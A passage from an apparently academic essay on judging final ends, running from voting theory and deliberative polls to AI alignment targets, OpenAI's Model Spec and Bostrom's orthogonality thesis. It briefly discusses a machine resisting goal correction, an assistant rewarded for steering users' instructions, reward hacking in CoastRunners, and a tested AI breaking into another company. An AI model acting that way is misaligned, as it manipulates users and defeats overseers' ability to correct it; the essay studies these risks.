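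Harsanyi needs the second correction because the first is a form of idealisation, and Caligula's wish for cruelty would survive it. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help him hurt another. Utilitarians should therefore ignore Caligula's wish for cruelty, though he remains a member of the moral community and his other wishes, such as wanting dinner, count as much as anyone's.

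Excluding Caligula's preferences is a judgement about the content of ends. His preferences meet the axioms as well as the farmer's do, so the theorem gives no ground for leaving them out. Harsanyi could say that he is only denying that cruelty has any claim on other people's help, not accusing Caligula of a mistake in reasoning. That makes Caligula unreasonable in Rawls's narrower sense. But Harsanyi still has to judge the content of ends to decide which have such a claim. The grass-counter harms nobody, so her end gets full weight however pointless it seems.

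The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a test that looks more neutral. It counts what people want for themselves and ignores what they want for others. This would exclude Caligula's cruel wishes, but it would also exclude a father's wish that his daughter recover from an illness. Anyone who counts the kind wishes but not the cruel ones is relying on Harsanyi's judgement again.

The exclusion also conflicts with the idea that makes the theorem attractive, which is that a society should just try to satisfy the preferences people have. Suppose the only recording of a long-dead victim's screams is about to decay. Caligula wants it preserved for his own enjoyment, and nobody else cares either way. Preserving it would satisfy one person and disappoint no one, but a society that gives sadism no weight has no reason to do it.

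Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay. He defended it as a limit on what goes into a social decision, whereas rights limit what may come out. Some laundering relies on a person's own standards, as when a society ignores a craving the smoker wishes he didn't have. Goodin also observed that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. A landowner who wants a road moved because it spoils his view will probably talk about traffic safety at the meeting. That keeps some bad reasons out of the debate, but he may still vote to protect his view. What people can decently say in public also depends on local standards, which in Marta's village might allow a man to argue openly that girls don't need school.

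### When a majority is likely to be right

Condorcet also gave a more encouraging argument for voting. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that each of $n$ voters has the same probability $p$ of choosing it, and that they vote independently. If $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters form a majority. If $p$ is 0.55, a single voter does only slightly better than a coin flip. The majority is right about 57% of the time with three such voters, about 84% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats this as the first and simplest of a family of results.

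The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single voter when each voter is worse than chance. If each of the 101 voters has a 0.45 probability of being right, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it is in tension with competence, because voters usually become competent by learning from evidence, much of which they share. If the Athenians all rely on the same merchant's reports about the Persian fleet, and his reports are misleading one time in ten, the assembly will be wrong about one time in ten, however many people attend. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises, but the claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones does not.

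The theorem also assumes that the voters' question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. There is a correct answer to whether a fleet would save Athens, but there may not be one to whether safety is worth more than a year of comfort, if Humeans are right about final ends. On Sharon Street's view, citizens could each answer correctly from their own standpoints and still disagree, so the majority would show only which standpoint was more common.

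Condorcet's theorem helps make sense of Rousseau's claim that an outvoted citizen was mistaken about the general will. If there is a fact about the common interest, and citizens vote on that fact rather than on what each wants for himself, the size of the majority is evidence against the minority's view. But even someone who thinks that ends can be correct still needs to show that voters are better than chance at recognising the correct ones. The theorem also assumes that voters err independently, and errors about ends are probably among the least independent, because children learn what is worth wanting from the people around them. If a whole village has grown up thinking that girls don't need school, a large majority there is hardly better evidence than one villager's opinion.

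### What happens when people talk

Voting takes people's opinions as they are, whereas discussion may change them. For several decades the political scientist James Fishkin has run Deliberative Polls to find out what a public would think if it had time and good conditions to consider an issue. The organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss balanced materials and question experts, and then repeat the survey.

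The best-known American example is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The organisers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and 523 completed the event. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions at home. The participants talked in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own views, and sent questions to panels of opposing experts. They considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They did not have to agree or vote, and gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

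On 26 of the proposals, the parties were sharply opposed at the start. At least 15% of Republicans were at one end of a scale from 0 to 10, at least 15% of Democrats were at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extremists. After the weekend the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. Some of the changes were very large:

| Proposal | Group | Support before | Support after |
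|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Accept fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Give every newborn a bond to use at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale. The control group hardly changed. The comparison with the control group matters most for people who began at 0 or 10, because they could move in only one direction.

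In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) argued instead that discussion tends to push groups towards a more extreme version of what their members already think. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for one side, and they also adjust their views to look good to the other members. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) add that these shifts appeared even in opinions people gave anonymously, and that views within each side became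 more alike.

The two sets of results are compatible. Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise and attributed this to their unusual setting. Participants met people they disagreed with, a moderator made sure they heard both sides, and they never had to reveal their final opinions to the group. So the effect of discussion depends heavily on who takes part and what they hear. Groups seem to be like Marta, whose wish to study could go either way depending on what she learned first.

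### Whether the new opinions are better

Large changes of opinion aren't necessarily improvements. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on small-group discussion, Luskin, Fishkin and others suggest judging discussion by whether it moves people towards the attitudes they would have with unlimited information and reflection. This is idealisation again, applied to a public, and nobody can observe the idealised attitudes directly.

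The best evidence of improvement is that some people dropped false beliefs. According to Fishkin, as reported by Colorado Politics (2026), many of the Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, but learned that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals had often been thinking about the national debt. A Humean would call these better opinions because the participants corrected their beliefs about means and consequences, even though they may have wanted the same things throughout the weekend.

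The questionnaires asked about policies, so they can't show how far anyone's final ends changed. If a Republican opposes immigration because he wants his town to stay as it is, he need not have any false belief about taxes, and he might be among the 40% who didn't change sides. Learning facts doesn't fully explain the changes in opinion either, since Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Perhaps people need to discuss a fact before they take it seriously, or perhaps they respond to the other participants as well as to the arguments.

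The changes in opinion also didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combine the 26 answers into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen back to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, participants showed little or no lasting change in their policy views.

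The lasting effect seems to have been a greater interest in politics. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. Shortly before the election they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, against 4 points in the control group. Much of that gap may not be due to the weekend, because the groups differed from the start. The control group was somewhat more conservative, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher. After adjusting for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues attribute only about 2 percentage points of extra support for Biden to the change in policy views over the weekend.

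Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversion matters if the purpose is to consult the public, since the weekend's opinions are the considered ones and people later forget what they learned. This is plausible for the facts about taxes. But people may also have later met considerations that the briefing materials left out, so their later opinions could be better. A follow-up survey could separate the two explanations by checking whether the people who reverted were the ones who had forgotten the facts. Repeating the weekend with several new samples, and with materials and experts chosen by different organisers, would help even more. If all the groups moved the same way, the results would be much better evidence of what the public would think on reflection.

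### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have used some of these methods to decide how their systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals online. The researchers turned the widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The researchers then trained a small model on each list. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

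The researchers looked for statements that were popular across different groups of participants. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out whatever people disagree about, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty. A society that wanted to assess its comprehensive ends would most need help with those disagreements.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to include such disagreements in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer difficult requests, including one for advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they thought was important to pay attention to in such a situation. Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one of these values to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The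 researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", whose arrows point from each value to the ones participants considered wiser. About 89% of the participants thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value highest.

This method comes closest to assessing ends instead of counting them, because it asks whether a change in what someone cares about is an improvement. The pianist came to understand her love of music better in a similar way. But a follower of a violent sect would also say that his recruits grow wiser as they learn to care about the cause. The graph records which changes 500 people approve of, based on stories written by a language model.

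The "Habermas machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is a system for finding a statement that a group can accept. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions are those people could agree to in free discussion. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements intended to win their support. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule that can handle Condorcet's circles picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In studies with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. Some of the agreement may still come from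 the wording, since a skilful draft can either resolve a disagreement about ends or hide it.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

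The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec leaves a lot open and that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the document. The participants also judged each request separately, without discussing it with anyone or weighing one principle against another, so the study was more like an ordinary opinion poll than Fishkin's weekend. OpenAI says that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

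In *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, Tallent (2025) hopes that platforms for public participation could let people express a general will about AI. OpenAI's participants were not exercising one by Rousseau's conditions, because most of the people affected had no say, and the company selected the requests, decided which changes to adopt, and was less willing to change the rules with the highest priority. OpenAI has reasons for keeping the final decision, since someone ranking single answers can't see whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But it never showed the participants the rules it had inferred from their rankings, so it doesn't know how many of them would have recognised those rules as what they wanted.

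## Building AI to serve present wishes, interests or agreed standards

Developers have to give an AI system a target long before anyone can find out what people would want on full reflection. Suppose Victor, who is 58, uses an AI agent that can move money between his accounts. Late one night he tells it to cash in his pension and put everything into his poker account. He has lost money at online poker for three years. He lives alone, his daughter is at college and partly depends on him, and he says he only feels alive at the table.

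### Six targets for one request

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things such an agent could align with. If it aligns with instructions, it does what Victor tells it. It closes the pension, and since he said "everything", it may also empty the account that holds next month's rent. King Midas had the same problem when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. Researchers had it too when they trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles without finishing the race. This target involves no view about ends, because the agent needn't know what Victor is trying to achieve.

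An agent aligned with expressed intentions works out what Victor means. It leaves the rent alone, and it may point out that he would pay less tax if he waited until April. Such an agent is hard to build, because people leave a lot unsaid, and understanding them may take a full model of their language, culture and institutions. But the agent is only improving Victor's choice of means. Someone with a Humean view of ends could approve of everything it does, even though understanding him better makes it more efficient at helping him lose his pension. Gabriel accepts that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. He adds that a system working much faster than people can't wait for them to form an intention about every step.

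The agent could instead learn Victor's preferences from what he does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that researchers most often use for this. The probability that a person makes a choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $U$ is utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably he picks what he prefers. At $\beta = 0$ he chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows he comes closer to always picking the best option. Suppose Victor plays on nine nights out of ten. Then $\beta\,(U_{\text{play}} - U_{\text{stop}}) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. If $\beta$ is 1, playing is worth 2.2 more to him than stopping. But the same behaviour fits a $\beta$ of −1 and a preference of 2.2 for stopping, which would describe a man who reliably does what he likes least. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018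 that favouring simpler models doesn't rule out readings of this kind. Compulsive gambling looks a little like the second reading, so the ambiguity matters for Victor.

Even if an AI correctly infers people's preferences from their choices, those preferences might not deserve much weight. Gabriel points out that addicts choose things that harm them, that some people want to hurt others, and that people lower their wants to match what they can get, as Marta did. An agent that serves revealed preferences defers to people's choices whatever produced them, and Gabriel sees no good reason for it to do so.

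Gabriel's fourth target is what Victor would want if he were informed and instrumentally rational, which is a simple version of the idealisation theories. An agent with this target ignores Victor's belief that he is a good player having bad luck. If Victor would drop the plan on learning his real record, the agent declines to help with it. But Victor might know the odds and still prefer one glorious month to twenty comfortable years. Gabriel, citing Hume, accepts that this target doesn't rule out self-destructive ends. He then considers a stronger conception of reason, on which a life spent counting blades of grass would be irrational because the goal is worthless. He sets it aside because philosophers dispute whether reason applies to ends, and those who think it does disagree about which ends it supports.

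An agent aligned with Victor's interests does what is good for him, whatever he wants. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, shelter, relationships and autonomy. The agent would probably refuse the transfer, or delay it and suggest that Victor ring his daughter. This approach assumes that people can judge what is good for someone independently of his wishes, but it doesn't assume that he is irrational if he doesn't want it. Gabriel thinks that people disagree much less about well-being than about rational ends. They may agree on what well-being includes, but they agree less on how to rank those goods. Victor could say that running his own life matters more to him than a secure old age. A person's interests also don't determine how he may treat others. If the agent could see the other players' cards, cheating might serve Victor's interests very well.

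The last target is values, meaning the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that. In practice designers can only supply beliefs about value, so they needn't wait for philosophers to decide whether objective values exist. Somebody still has to judge ends, and the result depends on whose beliefs the designers use. Under Mill's harm principle, Victor could spend his own money as he likes unless he harms someone else, so the agent would have to check whether his daughter needs it for her fees. Under an ethic centred on relationships, his isolation would also count against the plan. Gabriel prefers this target because principles can combine the other targets. The agent can follow people's directions within limits that protect interests and rights, and take account of animals, the natural world and people not yet born.

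### Agreement among people who disagree

If AI should follow values, the obvious choice is the correct ones, supposing that there are any. Gabriel argues against trying to find and install them:

1. No moral theory now available is likely to be the whole truth. Each of the main Western candidates has very implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided.
2. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument would probably not persuade everyone, because people can reason well and still disagree about how to live.
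3. Building the theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who don't accept it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.
4. So designers should look for principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons.

This argument doesn't depend on the Humean view, since it could be true even if some people's ends really are better than others'. Its claim is only that being right doesn't entitle those people to put their ends into a machine that everyone has to live with, much as being right about the fleet didn't entitle Themistocles to seize the silver.

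Human rights are one set of principles that might qualify. One person accepts them because she thinks life is sacred, another because he sees them as a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they have reduced suffering. Writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, would give Victor's agent little guidance. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more, but fewer people accept those in practice.

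Published codes of AI ethics also agree less than they appear to. A survey of 84 codes found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but with different interpretations of these terms. Companies had written the largest share, and few codes came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

Another method is Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel expects them to want safe systems and, more tentatively, opportunities for human control and limits on the gap between AI's winners and losers. Someone who might turn out to be a compulsive gambler, a contented professional or a gambler's daughter could reasonably want agents to wait a week before making a transfer like Victor's.

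Both methods start from the premise that people are free and equal, which some people reject. Caligula does, but a harder case is a religious ruler who sincerely believes that truth matters more than agreement, and that a machine which helps people leave the faith does them terrible harm. Gabriel could call him unreasonable in Rawls's narrower sense, since he won't offer others terms they could accept. The ruler would answer that he never accepted that standard. The second step of the argument applies here too, because evidence and argument probably won't persuade everyone that people are free and equal.

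Letting each society choose its own principles wouldn't solve this problem. Gabriel thinks designers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even those with wide local support. Such a constraint would presumably stop an agent in Marta's village from steering girls away from school. The constraint seems right, but it rests on a judgement about how people may treat one another, which the villagers might not share.

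Agreement can reduce imposition but can't remove it. Under liberal terms the ruler keeps his faith but loses the power to enforce it, whereas under his terms the others would lose their way of life. Someone who thinks the ruler's ends are unreasonable can prefer the liberal terms, and so can a Humean who just wants to live in peace with her neighbours. But designers who adopt these terms should admit that they are excluding some outlooks and explain why, because not everyone could accept the result.

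### The operator and everyone else

Victor may not control the agent he uses. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call whoever creates, runs and controls a system its operator. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with the operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

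They give an example of each kind of failure. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias. The program picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't get what he wanted. Mark builds a system that maximises the time people spend on a social network, and carries on after learning that it is making them much more politically polarised. His system does what he wants but seriously harms others, so it lacks social alignment.

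Now suppose the poker company runs Victor's agent. It learns that he deposits most after midnight, following a loss, and offers him a bonus then. The agent works perfectly for the company, and better engineering would make things worse for Victor. Korinek and Balwit therefore think that social alignment will generally need outside intervention through laws, social norms, markets and system design. They define ideal social alignment with the tools of welfare economics but accept that nobody can reach it. A society can settle only some comparisons. For example, it might rank a site that bars self-declared addicts above one that tries to attract them, without having a settled view on betting limits.

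Neither direct nor social alignment includes a test for final ends. Direct alignment takes the operator's goals as given, and social alignment ultimately relies on what society regards as desirable. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, ask what designers should do if a whole society is mistaken. They mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that some institutions and practices make systematic moral error less likely. Such institutions and practices would help a society improve its standards over time, but a company has to release its system under the standards people hold now.

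### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers make an earlier mistake by treating preferences as the basis of alignment. Expected utility theory requires Victor's preferences to be consistent, but it does not explain why human and animal lives matter, or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. That is why Caligula could satisfy all four axioms. On their view, people form preferences from values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences cannot tell which ones are acceptable.

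Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent needs complete preferences. The student who can't rank music against medicine might swap a medical place with a bonus for a music place, and then swap that for a medical place without the bonus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up worse off. Gustafsson uses trades like these to argue for completeness. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose reply they accept, points out that she can avoid the loss by never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Gustafsson would object that only the options she still has should matter to her now, but she has an obvious reason to remember what she gave up, since doing so helps her avoid the loss.

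Completeness could be dangerous in an AI assistant. Suppose designers reward it at each moment $t$ for how well the state of the world $s_t$ satisfies the instruction $c_t$ then in force, and it maximises the total:

$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

Suppose an assistant scores 0.6 a day for looking after Victor's pension, because markets are unpredictable, and 0.95 a day for placing the bets he asks for. Over thirty days it would score 18 for the pension and 28.5 for the bets, so it has an incentive to get him to ask for bets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes only when the instructions are the same, and that have no preference between one set of instructions and another. They admit that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

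They mainly propose that a system should follow the standards that fit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A good bank clerk who received Victor's request would ask whether anyone was pressuring him, explain the tax and tell him about the waiting period. It would not be the clerk's job to decide whether poker is worth living for. An agent could do the same, and Victor would get some protection without anyone needing a theory of what is good for him.

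But roles can have bad standards. A casino host who is excellent at his job keeps people like Victor at the table. To object to that, the negotiators have to judge the role itself, which requires a view about how gambling benefits and harms people. The standards they agree on will also depend on who takes part and how they decide. If a majority is enough, 60% of the people could agree on standards that exploit the other 40%, but if everyone has to agree, they may not settle on any standards.

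Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected to an earlier version of the proposal because he thinks the social sciences aren't advanced enough for people to design good roles and norms for AI. His example is China, which failed to devise new institutions in time to meet the challenge of industrial Europe and, in his view, ended up after decades of conflict with a form of government that caused massive suffering. He expects AI to bring faster change than industry did, and he expects past experience to be less useful as a guide because AI systems may have abilities and values unlike any human's. He also sees an advantage in expected utility theory, which gives researchers well-understood mathematics to build on.

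Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the mathematical objection well. They point out that researchers can learn very little from coherence alone, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. The objection about social science is harder to answer. Defenders of role standards can say that AI will at first mostly help people with existing work, so lawmakers and professions can extend their current norms and adjust them over time. That won't work if the change is sudden, though learning everybody's preferences in time might be even harder. Bankers had centuries to work out how a clerk should treat a customer, but general-purpose AI assistants have been widely used only since 2022.

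### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other but they aren't equally good either. She therefore rejects an assumption designers often make, that a system with the right standard will always rank one option higher or rank the two equally. In her view, the student choosing between music and medicine may not be missing any fact. Neither career is better, and the small bonus showed that they aren't equally good, so more information won't settle the choice. The student can still commit herself to music, and Chang holds that this commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it.

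In 2025 Chang proposed that AI systems should be able to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. An AI careers adviser that scored medicine at 0.71 and music at 0.69 would make it seem that there was a right answer, when the student has to decide for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers before they have formed a preference.

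Chang's account isn't Humean, because it assumes that options have values to compare, and commitment settles a choice only when comparing those values doesn't. So an agent following it can't hand every decision back to the user. If Victor claimed that a month of poker and a secure old age were on a par, the agent would have to judge whether that was true before deferring to him. Her proposal therefore requires the agent to have some ability to assess ends. But it also gives a reason to leave many decisions to users, which would hold even if the agent knew everything about them.

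### What OpenAI tells its models to serve

OpenAI has had to choose among these targets in practice. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI has organised the current version of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

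OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

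OpenAI lets users direct its models only within limits set by OpenAI and by developers, who must themselves stay within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the order of authority adopted in September 2025, which starts with "root" rules that nobody can override in a conversation, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines. OpenAI revised its account of this order in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them philosophically and practically similar.

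Under the guidance on human agency, the model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A user may ask it to argue from a particular point of view, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses the user would like to hear it. Mowshowitz also notes that the model should check with a user who might not endorse a request on reflection, which adds a small element of the informed-preference target.

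So the model should probably check that Victor means it, tell him the truth about his odds, and warn him that he can't easily undo the transfer. OpenAI now treats controlling side effects as a user-level principle, so he could presumably tell the model to go ahead anyway. If he seemed distressed or deluded, guidance from October 2025 would have the model acknowledge his feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. It is less clear what the model should do if he is calm and well informed and insists. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The job offers are easy in this way, since nobody is harmed if the person gets the hours she wants.

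The Model Spec comes closer to expressed intentions than to any of the other five targets. It also sets outer limits that protect interests, and the result resembles the combination of direction and constraint that Gabriel recommends. Within those limits, the model mostly takes the user's ends as given, so a Humean would find little to object to there. The limits express OpenAI's judgements about what people may do to others and, in some cases, to themselves.

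OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue directly, so a model's job isn't to work out what would be best for society. This is a sensible precaution, because a system could easily be wrong about what benefits humanity. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI doesn't think its current models fully reflect even the Spec, and that it revised the Spec following growing scrutiny after AI it was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face.

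But it means that society's interests depend largely on where OpenAI draws the limits, and OpenAI has interests of its own. A 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, since replaced, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. It also gives the model something like the standards of a good assistant, but the people affected haven't negotiated them.

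## Building AI to work out what people would or should want

Victor's agent takes his ends as given, within limits that other people set. A more ambitious designer could ask the machine to work out what Victor, or everybody, would want on reflection or ought to want. On the most hopeful view, designers wouldn't need to ask, because if some ends are unreasonable, a sufficiently intelligent machine might notice that its own were and give them up.

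### Would an intelligent machine correct its own ends?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that designers shouldn't count on this. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". One of his examples, which resembles the grass-counter, is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks it would be easier to build than a machine with human-like values.

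Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that such cases make the thesis false if it is taken literally. He defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to use. He argues that anyone who denies even this version would have to name a goal that no efficient machine could have. For that to be true, a whole society that badly wanted to build a machine with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources.

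The orthogonality thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational, and claims only that he needn't be unintelligent. There might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could be superb at reaching its goals and still lack what it needs to understand those facts. The thesis therefore doesn't settle whether ends can be irrational. Someone who thinks it is irrational to spend eternity counting sand can accept the thesis and conclude that a machine could pursue an irrational end extremely well.

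Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, say that a machine isn't really intelligent if it finds sophisticated means to pointless ends. Bostrom could accept this use of the word, since he wants to predict what powerful machines would do, and a machine built to count grains of sand would keep counting them whether or not people called it intelligent.

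A machine that wants sand counted in ten years' time might also resist correction, because it can expect less counting if someone changes its goal. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final ends drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those ends are. The pianist, for example, found out what she loved about music only when she had to make a hard choice. A machine unsure of its own ends might be open to reasoning about them too.

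### Learning a final goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that this uncertainty could lead a machine to ethics. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers a superintelligent machine whose makers want as many paperclips as possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can program a complex goal in full. Do staples count as paperclips? Do clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper into more clips? The machine has to learn the answers.
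2. It learns them by making its goal more specific and checking how well each version coheres with its beliefs and its other aims.
3. Coherence extends over time. A machine whose future self will undo its plans is at war with itself, like someone who books a painful operation for a Tuesday knowing that she will cancel it when the day comes.
4. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant. What matters is that the same goal continues through all of them.
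5. The connection also runs backwards. The machine's designers are its predecessors, so it has to make its goal cohere with theirs. They wanted clips to hold paper together, so it will make useful ones.
6. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either. The machine therefore has to look for a goal that coheres with everyone's, and this is at least very close to ethical reasoning.

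The second step is meant to solve an old puzzle. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which must have been the real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that coherence can guide the change but is too formal to count as a further goal. People specify their ends in much the same way.

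Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He admits that a machine might have a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as maximising the number of objects with an exact shape and composition, and says people would then still be in serious trouble.

Even for complex goals, the fifth and sixth steps are doubtful. A machine can know exactly what its designers wanted without wanting it too. Caligula knows what his victims want, and his beliefs about them cohere with his wish to hurt them. Blurring the line between one agent and another doesn't help the argument, because the machine can treat only agents that share its goal as its successors. Petersen gives a good counterexample in a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), which observes that evolution made people reproduce by making food, sex and caring for children rewarding,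 and that people have found ways to enjoy the rewards without having children. People who learn this about their desires don't usually conclude that they ought to have more children.

Coherence also leaves open how much weight each aim should get. Petersen discusses the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Suppose, Petersen says, that Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks there must be a better and a worse way to combine the scores, since people agonise over such choices and don't just toss a coin. Ruth Chang would say that the jobs may be on a par, in which case there is no answer for a machine to find and Raiffa has to commit himself to one of the jobs.

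A machine that learns its goals may also be tempted to learn convenient ones. In a method that Bostrom favours, the machine considers many possible utility functions $U_i$ and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. It then scores a possible world $w$ by

$$\hat U(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \text{ is right} \mid w)\; U_i(w)$$

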